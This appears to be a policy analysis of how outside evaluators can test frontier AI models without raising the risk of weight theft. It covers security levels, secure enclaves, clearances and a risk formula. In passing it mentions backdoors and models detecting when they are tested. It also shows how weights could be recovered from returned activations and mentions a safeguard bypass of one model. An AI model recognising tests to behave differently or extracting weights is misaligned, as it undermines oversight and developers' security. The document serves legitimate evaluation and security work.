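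Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have to state which attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. They agree to limit who can reach unreleased weights, to make the software that handles the weights harder to abuse, and to check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who might be able to read the weights. The code also requires evaluators to have "appropriate" information security, which could mean anything from a locked office to SL3, and to agree to protect confidential information.

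Mitch and colleagues describe three stricter systems: a law with government inspections, security conditions for selling AI to the federal government, and an industry certificate. They expect the law to give the best security and to cost companies the most. All three would rely on outsiders to check that developers comply, either government inspectors and hackers or private auditors. Better enforcement would therefore give more outsiders inside knowledge of a developer's defences.

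### What level have developers reached?

No leading developer appears to have published an independent assessment of its RAND level, so estimates must rely on indirect evidence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers may already take the measures in the lower levels of their scale for secrets. SL5 is years away even on the Task Force's schedule, partly because today's AI chips lack some of the protections it requires.

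Anthropic's own account of its security suggests a level in between. The company reportedly limits how much data can leave its servers, as RAND recommends from SL3 up. But it only started cutting the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights in April 2026, and at SL3 nobody should have standing access. The best-protected developers are therefore probably between SL2 and SL3, with a few stronger measures, and others may be lower. If so, a well-funded state operation could probably steal the weights directly from the developer and would not need to go through an evaluator.

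### One request at three levels

Suppose that an evaluator wants to find out whether a model can tell when someone is testing it. The evaluator asks to record the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally at each layer, while it answers 1,000 questions. If each answer is 500 tokens long and the activations take up 2 megabytes per token, as in the earlier example, the full record is a terabyte:

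1,000 × 500 × 2 MB = 1,000,000 MB = 1 TB

This is as large as the trillion-parameter model in the earlier examples.

**At SL3, the developer can allow the test but has to limit it.** The evaluator could use the machine with limited output, but exporting the full record at 1 gigabyte a month would take 83 years. It would be better to analyse the activations on that machine and export only a two-byte score per token, 1 megabyte in total, showing how strongly the model seemed to suspect a test. The isolated room would also work, and the evaluator could look at everything there without exporting it.

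A certified service that returned activations would be riskier than it sounds. Many steps inside a model multiply a list of numbers, x, by a table of weights, W, to get a new list, y:

y = Wx

Someone who sees enough different pairs of x and y can solve for W. If each list has 10,000 numbers, W contains 100 million weights, and 10,000 suitable pairs are enough to recover them. At two bytes per number, the pairs take up 400 megabytes and the weights 200. Stealing weights this way therefore uses more data than copying them, so a strict output limit stops both. Without a limit, someone could recover a large part of the model from a service that never outputs its weights.

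**At SL4, the evaluator can't do the test itself.** Third parties may never enter the protected setup or access the weights. The evaluator couldn't work from outside either, because the hardware that connects the setup to the outside world should accept only requests to run the model and, if necessary, to train it. The developer's own staff could run the evaluator's analysis inside and send out the megabyte of scores. RAND neither suggests nor forbids this. The evaluator would then have to trust the developer to run the right analysis on the right model, which outside testing is partly meant to avoid.

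**At SL5, whether outsiders may work with the weights depends on whose rules the developer follows.** RAND expects some interpretability research on the isolated network, but only staff could do it, because SL5 keeps SL4's ban on third parties. Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, an outside evaluator could send in its code, wait for the developer to test and sign it, and read the results in the secure area with an escort. The wait could be a serious obstacle, since researchers usually study a model's internals by trial and error. If the developer took one working day to approve each change to the code, a test of 20 working days would allow about 20 attempts.

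## Can evaluators run deep tests without holding the weights?

Evaluators can mostly run deep tests without holding the weights. They can fine-tune a model, read its activations and look for hidden behaviour while the weights stay on the developer's machines. Each method has a drawback for the evaluator, usually slower work or less secrecy for its test questions. Secure enclaves, hardware that hides data even from the machine's operator, could keep the questions secret, but nobody appears to have used one for a deep test of a frontier model yet.

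### Why queries alone fall short

The best-known argument for deeper access is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues. With queries alone, the results depend on which prompts the evaluator thinks of. Charnock and colleagues cite the paper's finding that queries are unreliable for detecting backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. Hurel and colleagues cite its point that someone who doesn't know how a model is built can easily misjudge why it gave an answer.

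Rare behaviour shows the problem most clearly. Suppose a model picks the dangerous option in a multiple-choice question once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who sees only the answers needs about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing it happen even once:

1 − 0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.95

An evaluator who can see the probability of each token can read the figure off a single query.

Much of the evidence for deeper tests comes from models with public weights, so the value of these tests for closed frontier models is partly a guess. Evaluators have also found a lot through queries, including CAISI's way of hijacking ChatGPT Agent. Casper and colleagues' argument is strongest for backdoors and hidden abilities. It is weaker for a test like Zero Energy, because a model that breaks in has shown that it can.

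Charnock and colleagues would match the level of access to the need. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model, and grey-box access for a model significantly more capable than the last. They would keep white-box access mainly for the largest increases in ability and for cases where the release decision depends on the result. This would limit the number of tests that expose a model's internals. But somebody has to judge the size of the increase before the test, and a model with a well-hidden ability might look like a minor update and get only a shallow test that misses that ability.

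### Five ways to keep the weights in place

| Arrangement | Who controls the machine | What leaves it | Main theft route left | What the evaluator loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer remote interface | The developer | Answers, token probabilities and any activations requested | A stolen login; working out weights from the numbers returned | Secrecy of its questions; any method the interface doesn't support |
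| Evaluator's code, run by the developer | The developer | Results | Code that hides secrets in the results | Secrecy of its method; the chance to watch the test |
| Work on the developer's premises | The developer | Approved results and whatever visitors remember | A bribed or planted visitor | Secrecy of its questions; time |
| No-export remote environment | The developer or its cloud company | Checked results and whatever the screen shows | A hijacked session | Secrecy of its questions; its own copy of the transcripts |
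| Secure enclave | Whoever rents it, without being able to see inside | Results that both sides agreed to release | Flaws in the hardware or software; secrets hidden in the results | Time spent reviewing code; freedom to improvise |

**A richer remote interface** adds functions to the ordinary API. To fine-tune a model, for example, the evaluator uploads training examples, the developer's servers train a copy, and the evaluator sends questions to that copy without receiving it. Tlaie and Farrell describe other tests that would work this way. In one, the evaluator adds a "steering vector", a list of numbers, to the model's activations to make it more cautious, for example, and compares the answers with and without it.

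A steering test only needs to return text, so it reveals little more than an ordinary query. Returning activations in bulk is riskier because someone with enough of them could work out weights. The developer may therefore prefer to return only a score.

**Sending code to the developer** allows tests that the interface doesn't support. The evaluator writes a program and tries it on a mock model, which takes the same inputs as the real one but has made-up contents. The developer's staff then read the program, run it on the real model and send back the results. They have to read it carefully because a program that appears to calculate an average could hide other data in the decimals. Limiting the size of the results also helps, but even a small file could contain a description of the model's design.

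The evaluator also has to trust the developer to use the right model. Tlaie and Farrell suggest checking the model's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. But this works only if the evaluator trusts the machine that calculates the hash, which here belongs to the developer.

**Working on the developer's premises** is the arrangement Tlaie and Farrell prefer, but they call it unfeasible for now. AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and governments may fear that foreign inspectors would spy. Both obstacles apply to compulsory inspections across borders. A METR researcher visiting a developer in California mainly needs the developer's invitation, and Tlaie and Farrell suggest voluntary visits in the meantime.

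Other industries already have procedures for hosting auditors. Charnock and colleagues mention document reading rooms, escorts, visitor screening and bans on connecting outside devices to the wireless network. All this takes up the developer's staff time, so they suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation.

If the model can be reached only from inside the building, a hacker abroad can't use an evaluator's login, but a dishonest visitor can still misuse it. Even an honest visitor may unintentionally carry know-how from one developer to the next. Developers seem to deal with these risks by choosing people they already know. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) observes that access to frontier weights tends to go to evaluators with close ties to the developer, such as those it employs.

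**A no-export remote environment** resembles RAND's machine with limited output. The evaluator logs in from its own office and can run its own code on the weights, so it can work by trial and error without asking for approval at every step. It can't download anything, and results wait in a queue until the developer has checked them.

Someone who hijacks the session faces the same barrier, so the weights are fairly safe. Documents are less safe, because anyone can photograph a screen. The evaluator also can't keep copies of its transcripts, which makes it harder to recheck old results. In August 2026, Anthropic found a break-in from January by rechecking stored transcripts. The developer could store the transcripts for the evaluator, but the evaluator would then depend on the developer for its own evidence.

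### Who gets to see the test questions?

In all of these arrangements except the enclave, the developer can see what the evaluator asks. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that this makes the results less trustworthy and that most proposals for secure testing protect only the developer.

They define the problem with four sets of information. P_M is what the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator. They call it a mutual privacy problem when both pairs overlap:

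P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

Weights and activations belong in the first overlap, because the developer guards them and a deep test uses them. Test questions can end up in the second. The developer may not care about the questions themselves, but it wants to be sure the evaluator stays within the agreed limits, and the easiest way to check is to read what the evaluator sends.

Evaluators have good reasons to keep questions secret. If a question gets into a model's training data, even by accident, the model may repeat a memorized answer instead of working it out. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of the 31 models it examined. Questions about weapons or hacking can also contain secrets, and a copy in the developer's logs gives a thief a second place to look for them.

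Bucknall and colleagues compare a developer that knows the test in detail to Volkswagen, whose cars recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the model throughout.

Some developers promise not to keep certain customers' queries, but an evaluator has no obvious way to check. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, therefore ran OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set.

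An evaluator exposes its questions to the developer whether it works in the developer's building or through an ordinary API, so one that already uses an API gives up little extra secrecy by working on site. In either case, it can limit the damage by treating every question it has used as known and writing new ones for the next test, though replacing a large set of questions written by specialists would be expensive.

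The other objection, that evaluators who work on-site become less independent, is harder to dismiss. After weeks alongside a developer's staff, they may come to share the staff's views, and the developer can end the visit. But remote evaluators can also lack independence. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol over an API, and OpenAI still had to approve METR's summary of the tests. A contract that lets evaluators publish without approval, and lets the developer delete only genuine secrets, would probably protect their independence more than testing remotely.

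Working closely with a developer also has advantages. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic staff who read the report of an early test by METR, then called ARC, and realised they could have helped METR find more worrying behaviour if they had known its methods. Anthropic similarly says that sustained work with CAISI and the UK's AISI lets outsiders find more complex flaws than a single test does. An evaluator could get some of the benefits of both closeness and distance by discussing its methods openly while keeping some questions secret from the developer.

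A neutral go-between could run the test and show each side only what it needs. But Bucknall and colleagues doubt that developers would give up that much control, and the go-between would be an attractive target because it would hold both sides' secrets. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data that stays encrypted, is another option, but Tlaie and Farrell say it is still far from ready for modern language models. The remaining option is to use enclaves.

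### An enclave evaluation, step by step

A secure enclave encrypts everything it holds in memory, using a key that it creates when it starts and destroys when it stops. (The "Weight Enclaves" in the draft SL5 standard are different. They are closed-off parts of a developer's network.) The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to make a signature that nobody can forge. With this signature, the chip can prove which software is running, a process called attestation.

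Trask and colleagues describe an evaluation using PySyft, software made by the nonprofit OpenMined:

1. **Preparation.** The developer gets the weights and the code that runs the model ready. The evaluator does the same with its questions and its own code.
2. **Launch.** One side rents a machine with an enclave and starts it with the agreed software. That side can switch the machine off but has no other special powers.
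3. **Attestation.** As each layer of software loads, the machine records its hash, and the chip signs the full list. Each side asks for this list and includes a random number in its request, so that nobody can pass off an old list as new. It then checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. If anything differs, it sends nothing.
4. **Rehearsal.** If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, each can upload a mock version of its model or questions for the other to practise on.
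5. **Upload.** Each side sends its real material over an encrypted connection that only the attested enclave can read.
6. **Approval.** Each side reads the other's code. Either can black out secret parts, but software in the enclave checks that those parts use only basic operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
7. **Run and release.** Once both sides have approved, the enclave runs the test and gives the results to whoever they agreed should have them. It then shuts down.

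The blacked-out code in step 6 is possible because even secret code consists of ordinary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, and only the way the developer combines those operations is secret.

### What the pilots did

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a small trial in 2024 by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AISI. The partners put GPT-2, an old public model, in an enclave with five rows of a public biology dataset. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%, was machine time. The evaluator could see the model's design, though not its weights, so the arrangement wouldn't have kept a proprietary model's design secret.

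The first test with real secrets came two years later. In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outsiders had tested one of Google's Gemini Flash Lite models this way. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used unpublished questions from the industry group MLCommons on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute then used its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators never saw the weights, and Google DeepMind saw neither the questions nor the answers.

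This was a real test with a commercial model, but not a deep one. The evaluators sent prompts and read answers, which they could also have done over an API without seeing the weights. The enclave mainly protected the questions.

Even that protection depended partly on trusting Google. An enclave is meant to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer work together against its user. Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its services also signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI couldn't inspect all of the model's software because rewriting it with only public components would have taken too much work. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. Google probably had no wish to steal the questions, but an evaluator worried about that would want someone else to run the cloud and check the attestation.

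### Size, speed and cost

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, so its weights presumably took up less than that. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would take up 1,000 gigabytes, so its weights alone would need at least 13 such chips. Trask and colleagues name groups of connected enclaves as the next step. More chips would also create more side channels, which are signals, such as timing or power use, that let an attacker infer what a machine is doing.

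The cost in speed may be small. Trask and colleagues give a figure of less than 5%, but it comes from Nvidia and they didn't measure it in their test. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, did measure the cost for a smaller public model, Llama-3.1-8B, on an Amazon enclave that couldn't use a graphics chip:

| Machine | Cost of 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
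| Enclave, four processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary machine, four processor cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Ordinary machine with a graphics chip | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave was only about 10% slower than the same number of ordinary cores, but it cost 2.2 times as much, mainly because it needed a larger machine. The lack of a graphics chip was a far bigger problem. It also forced Schnabl and colleagues to compress the model, which then scored 51.4% on the MMLU exam, compared with 58.9% uncompressed. In a safety test, a compressed model might fail a task that the full model could do.

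The price of the Gemini test does not appear to be public, but developing the method has been expensive. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* lists a two-year, $10.9 million grant for OpenMined's work. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and on reading code. NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect the secrets of developers and data owners, so American government testers may eventually use the method too.

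### What an enclave can't promise

Enclaves have flaws, like any other hardware. Schnabl and colleagues list side channels and attacks that make a chip misidentify where its data is stored. If the manufacturer's secret keys leaked, an attacker could fake the attestation. A developer can refuse to use a version with a known flaw, but that doesn't help if someone has already used the flaw to steal the weights. It would therefore be rash to put frontier weights in an enclave on an evaluator's premises without also securing the premises. It is safer to put the enclave in a site that the developer would trust with the weights even without it.

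The results are also a security risk. If an evaluator's hidden code could read the weights and send out unlimited data, it could disguise the weights as results. The developer and evaluator would have to agree on a strict size limit for the results, as with code that the developer runs itself. And if the evaluator takes the model's answers away, as AVERI did, someone could still steal them from the evaluator.

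Unlike the other arrangements, attestation can prevent a developer from quietly testing one version of a model and selling another. Schnabl and colleagues' system publishes a signed record that links the model's hash to its test result. If the developer later runs the public version in an enclave too, users can check that it is the model that passed.

### Ordinary security controls

Most evaluators will keep using accounts and laptops for some time. Hurel and colleagues list controls for this kind of access and roughly divide responsibility for them. Their list makes the developer responsible for the technical controls and usually has the developer and evaluator share the others. It assigns none to the evaluator alone, which is slightly odd, since the evaluator runs its own laptops.

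| Control | Theft route it mainly closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials that expire automatically | Accounts left open after a test | Theft during the test |
| Hardware security keys | Stolen or guessed passwords | API keys that programs use; dishonest staff |
| Access only to the model and task in question | One login that opens several models | Misuse of the assigned model |
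| Session logs that somebody reviews | Slow copying and distillation | A theft that finishes before the review |
| A check of the evaluator's security before access | Theft through badly protected laptops and servers | Mistakes made after the check |
| Screening of the evaluator's staff | Some planted or vulnerable insiders | People with clean records |
| Rules for storing and destroying data | Theft of old transcripts and documents | Copies taken before deletion |

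These controls are less impressive than an enclave but better suited to the known incidents. One group used a contractor's login to reach Claude Mythos Preview, and an enclave around some other test wouldn't have stopped them.

Reviewing session logs can conflict with keeping test questions secret. If the developer can't read an evaluator's questions, it can't tell a legitimate request from a thief's by the content. It can still count the requests, limit them and check where they come from, but the evaluator would have to read the contents itself and report any requests its staff didn't send.

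## Would security clearances and cleared facilities help?

Security clearances and cleared facilities would make a few tests safer, mainly those that involve government secrets, detailed design documents or a copy of the weights. For ordinary tests over an API, they would add months of delay and do little to protect a carelessly stored access key. The United States has begun to test frontier models in classified settings, but nonprofits such as METR have no clear way to take part.

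### Classified testing so far

CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, according to NIST, which has not said how often this happens. CAISI also runs the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from across the government who give feedback on national security evaluations. Its founding members in November 2024 included the Pentagon, the Department of Energy's national laboratories and the Department of Homeland Security. They already have cleared staff and secure buildings, which CAISI could hardly afford on its small budget.

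One publicly known classified test took place in 2024. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, tested in a top-secret environment whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal dangerous nuclear information. The specialists needed that setting because a good question about a bomb's design can itself be secret. The precautions were mainly meant to protect the government's knowledge, but they would also have made it harder to steal anything of Anthropic's.

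### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking skills. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

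The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners". That access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, which the order doesn't define. It also doesn't specify a RAND security level or require the officials who use a model to hold clearances.

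CAISI has no role in the order, as Axios pointed out, although the agencies must consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that CAISI had to take down the announcement of its May agreements soon after publishing it.

The White House has not published the framework. According to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the White House finished the document on 1 August and showed it to selected companies at a meeting a few days later. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that attendees could not scan or photograph it, so they have had to rely on memory.

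According to leaked terms reported in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers only closed models. During the 30-day review, the government would limit which employees can use a model, store models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who used them. These are sensible precautions against spies and stolen logins. However, officials from several agencies would take part, so more people would have access. In September, Axios's sources said it was still unclear who those people would be.

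If "store" means that the government keeps its own copy of the weights, the framework creates a new and very attractive target for thieves. If it means that the developer or a cloud company runs the model in a secure data centre, the officials are only users working under tight security.

It is also unclear whether the reviews have started. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models", but did not name the companies involved or say whether any had shared an unreleased model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that "access" could mean using a company's service, running a copy inside a government system or testing the security of classified networks.

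Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued to obtain the framework on 1 September. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. So outsiders can't check whether the insider-risk rules are any good.

Developers may also find it hard to refuse. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center is a left-leaning think tank and a critic of the president, but OpenAI confirmed the request. A developer that distrusted the government's security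 might reasonably worry about what would happen if it withheld a model.

### How an American organisation gets cleared

A personal clearance isn't enough to let someone take classified work back to the office. The employer needs a facility clearance, a government decision that the organisation as a whole can be trusted with classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles most of these. The process works roughly as follows:

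1. A government agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, sponsors the organisation and confirms that it needs classified information for a particular contract. An organisation can't sponsor itself.
2. The organisation declares its foreign owners, directors, debts, income and contracts. If DCSA sees a risk of foreign control, it may demand changes, which range from a formal promise by the board to handing control to American citizens whom the government has approved.
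3. The organisation appoints a security officer and an official responsible for insider threats. Both must be US citizens with clearances, and so must the most senior manager.
4. If the organisation wants to keep classified material on its own premises, DCSA has to approve the storage and the computers. It can avoid this by working only at a government site.
5. DCSA inspects the organisation from time to time. The organisation must report security incidents, suspicious contacts and changes in its ownership.

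The government pays for the background investigations, but the organisation pays for its security staff and building work. A room for the most sensitive intelligence can cost hundreds of dollars per square foot. At $500, for example, a 4,000-square-foot office would cost $2 million. The paperwork commonly takes months, and staff must also wait for their personal clearances, so an evaluator starting from nothing should probably allow at least a year.

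The ownership review could be awkward for an evaluator that works for several governments, because it will have more to explain than an ordinary defence contractor. METR, for example, would probably have to declare its work for the European Union's AI Office as a foreign contract, though DCSA might well accept it.

Finding a government sponsor is the harder problem. A facility clearance is for access to classified information, and the US government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. A developer's weights are normally a trade secret, so an agency has no grounds to sponsor a clearance for a private test of them. CAISI could solve this by hiring a nonprofit to help with a classified evaluation, but the nonprofit would then be working for the government and might need its permission to publish.

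### Proposals for cleared testers and shared sites

The most specific proposal comes from Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank. Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch mistakes. She suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the models. These centres are private organisations that work almost entirely for the government. Cleared federal agencies would make the final decision.

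The research centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. Because their outside work is limited, they don't depend on developers for money, but they do depend on the Pentagon, which may matter if an assessment embarrasses it. Liu accepts that another layer of review would take time and money.

US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would have the Department of Energy offer classified testing of advanced AI and let the department demand a developer's code, training data and weights. It also calls for third-party assessments. The department has long guarded nuclear secrets, but the bill would let one government programme obtain several companies' most valuable files.

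The June 2026 presidential memorandum that offers developers help with vetting also creates an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of leading specialists from outside government and calls for high-security computing facilities, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that officials must also plan a dedicated AI test range for national security. If the government uses the reserve and the test range for evaluations, a few academics and nonprofit researchers could get clearances through the reserve and work at the range.

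*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* also proposes a shared pilot facility that relies more on hardware than on vetting. Secure enclaves would hold the model, a standard interface would show evaluators what happens inside it without revealing its weights, and a controlled exit would limit which results could leave. The enclave technology is ready for use, according to the proposal, but the interface still has to be built and tested.

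These plans mostly send the work to organisations that already have clearances, or let uncleared people work behind technical barriers. None would clear METR or Apollo Research as they are. Both approaches are quicker than clearing a small nonprofit, but sending the work to cleared organisations would leave out many of the most experienced testers of frontier models.

A shared site would be easier to guard than many separate ones. Suppose that five evaluators each hold one developer's secrets and each has a 4% chance of a serious theft in a given year. On average, 0.2 developers a year would lose their secrets:

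5 × 0.04 = 0.2

If all five moved into a shared site with a 2% chance of theft, and a thief there took everything, the average would fall to 0.1 (0.02 × 5). These figures are invented to illustrate that sharing helps only if the site is harder to rob than an average evaluator, despite attracting more determined thieves.

### Britain's Huawei centre

Britain ran a similar arrangement for telecoms equipment for about a decade. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 to examine the source code of the Chinese company's products before and after British phone companies used them. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who needed Developed Vetting (DV) security clearance.

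In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself, and wanted government experts to play a larger part. The government left the staff who checked Huawei's equipment on the company's payroll, partly so they would keep full access to its code and engineers. In 2014 it added an oversight board, which the head of the National Cyber Security Centre later chaired. Auditors from Ernst & Young checked every year that Huawei's headquarters wasn't interfering.

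The centre was good at finding problems. In 2019, the board reported that one product contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption program, and that some were old and had known flaws. The National Cyber Security Centre attributed the problems to poor engineering rather than the Chinese state. The following year, the board reported flaws in broadband equipment so serious that British companies had to take "extraordinary action" to protect their networks.

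It was less good at getting problems fixed. In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance about the risks from Huawei's equipment, and a year later it reported no material progress on the problems it had raised. The staff also struggled to prove the code they had examined was the code running on British networks, because Huawei's process for turning source code into finished software didn't give consistent results. AI evaluators have the same problem when they can't confirm that the model they tested is the one on sale.

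In July 2020 the British government told phone companies to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. American sanctions had cut Huawei off from many of its usual chips, and the National Cyber Security Centre no longer thought it could vouch for products made with replacements. The centre's work had informed British policy for years, but the sanctions did more to end the arrangement than anything its staff found in the code.

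The centre is an encouraging but limited precedent for preventing theft. Huawei let testers vetted by the British government read its source code for years, and nobody has reported that they leaked it. But the centre was meant to protect Britain from Huawei rather than to stop testers from stealing the code, and the public reports contain little about attempted theft.

An AI developer could copy the Banbury design by employing cleared testers in a separate building and letting a government board supervise them. The developer would keep control of its secrets, and the government could rely on the vetting. The testers' independence would be the weak point, as it was in Banbury, and an outside auditor would only partly fix that.

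### Benefits and drawbacks

Security clearance gives an evaluator protections it can't buy. Investigators can check government files that private employers never see, and counter-intelligence officers can warn about a particular spy or fake recruiter. American law also makes it a crime to lose defence secrets through gross negligence, whereas a prosecutor in a trade-secrets case has to prove intent. But a developer's weights aren't automatically defence secrets, so the stricter law wouldn't necessarily cover them, and an agency can't easily sponsor a private test of them.

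The security of a cleared facility still depends on the people who run it. In 2016 an employee of the CIA's hacking unit copied between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data from one of the agency's secure networks. An internal CIA review found that staff had shared administrators' passwords, that the unit had no effective controls on portable drives and that old data stayed available indefinitely. The agency learned of the theft about a year later, when WikiLeaks began publishing the files. Even 180 gigabytes is more than the 144-gigabyte compressed copy of a trillion-parameter model described earlier.

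Clearances also leave fewer people to do the work. Suppose that an evaluator has four specialists in a subject, and that each has a 50% chance of being both eligible for a clearance and willing to go through the process. The chance that no more than one of them can join the test is

0.5^4 + 4 × 0.5^4 ≈ 0.31

So nearly a third of the time, either nobody could do the test or nobody could check the result.

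Secrecy also has drawbacks. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that researchers and American allies have to guess what the framework contains. A public version would have helped them plan. In late June, Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings. UK AISI's public account of its July incident let other evaluators learn from its mistakes, and a classified laboratory might not have been free to publish one.

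Clearances make the most sense for tests that need classified questions or access to the model's weights. For tests over an API, which are far more common, an expiring login and a hardware security key would do more to prevent theft, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

### Nationality

A US clearance is normally open only to citizens. A foreign expert with rare skills can sometimes get limited access, but never to top-secret material. Requiring clearances would therefore shut out many researchers at American nonprofits and universities. It would also shut out nearly everyone at AISI, unless the US and UK agreed to recognise each other's vetting, as they already do for much of their shared defence work.

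On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to stop foreigners using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so access briefly depended more on nationality than on vetting. Anthropic then suspended both models for everyone. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, called the ban "chaotic". According to the think tank Third Way, no systematic evaluation preceded the order. Another company had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety tests.

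The legal basis is disputed. American export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country, even if it happens inside the United States. According to an analysis in the Harvard Law Review, it is doubtful whether this covers using a model, since the answers don't exist until somebody asks for them. The government could instead have listed the weights as a controlled item, but in May 2025 it scrapped the rule that would have created a category for them.

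The episode was a warning for evaluators, because a British tester with DV clearance was apparently just as foreign under the restrictions as an anonymous customer. Defense One reports that even parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute. The models returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

AISI ran into another barrier in September, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute early access. This was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro, which cites the Financial Times. Similar American organisations did get access. British officials reportedly saw signs of a wider protectionist shift among American companies, but Anthropic has not confirmed its reason. Only the week before, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release, so not every American developer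 had shut it out.

Access for a foreign institute can also mean access for its government. In April, Britain's counterparts to the NSA said they could use Mythos through AISI, according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). That can help a close ally defend its own networks, but a developer that gives a foreign institute a login should ask who else will use it.

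AISI's exclusion had ended by December, when it reported results from a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2. It is still unclear whether the White House framework lets developers share covered models with foreign governments, a question Conner also raises. Until that is settled, AISI can't be sure of access to the model after Mythos 5.2, however strictly its staff are vetted.

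## How much risk do evaluators add, and when is it worth taking?

Evaluators that can only send queries add almost nothing to the risk that someone steals a model's weights, but evaluators that held copies could add a lot, especially if the developer was well defended. Nobody has measured either risk, but a formula shows what each depends on.

### A simple model

Suppose that thieves have a chance d of stealing the weights from the developer in a given year, and a chance e of stealing them from each of n evaluators. If these chances are independent, the probability that the weights leak from at least one place is

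1 − (1 − d)(1 − e)^n

Take five evaluators that each have a 2% chance of losing the weights. (These figures are invented, as are the others used with the formula below.) A poorly defended developer might have a 30% chance of its own, and a hardened one 5%:

1 − 0.70 × 0.98^5 ≈ 0.37

1 − 0.95 × 0.98^5 ≈ 0.14

The evaluators add about 7 percentage points to the risk of theft in the first case and 9 in the second. That is less than a fifth of the first developer's total risk but nearly two-thirds of the second's. Evaluators account for a larger share of the risk as developers improve their own security, so a developer that spends heavily on guarding its data centres will get less protection for its money if it also gives evaluators copies of its model.

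Hardly any evaluators appear to hold a copy of the weights, so e is close to zero for most of them and the total risk stays close to d. For evaluators that study the weights on the developer's machines, e is somewhere between zero and its value for those that hold a copy. If e were 0.1% for each of them, five would raise the hardened developer's risk from 5% to about 5.5%.

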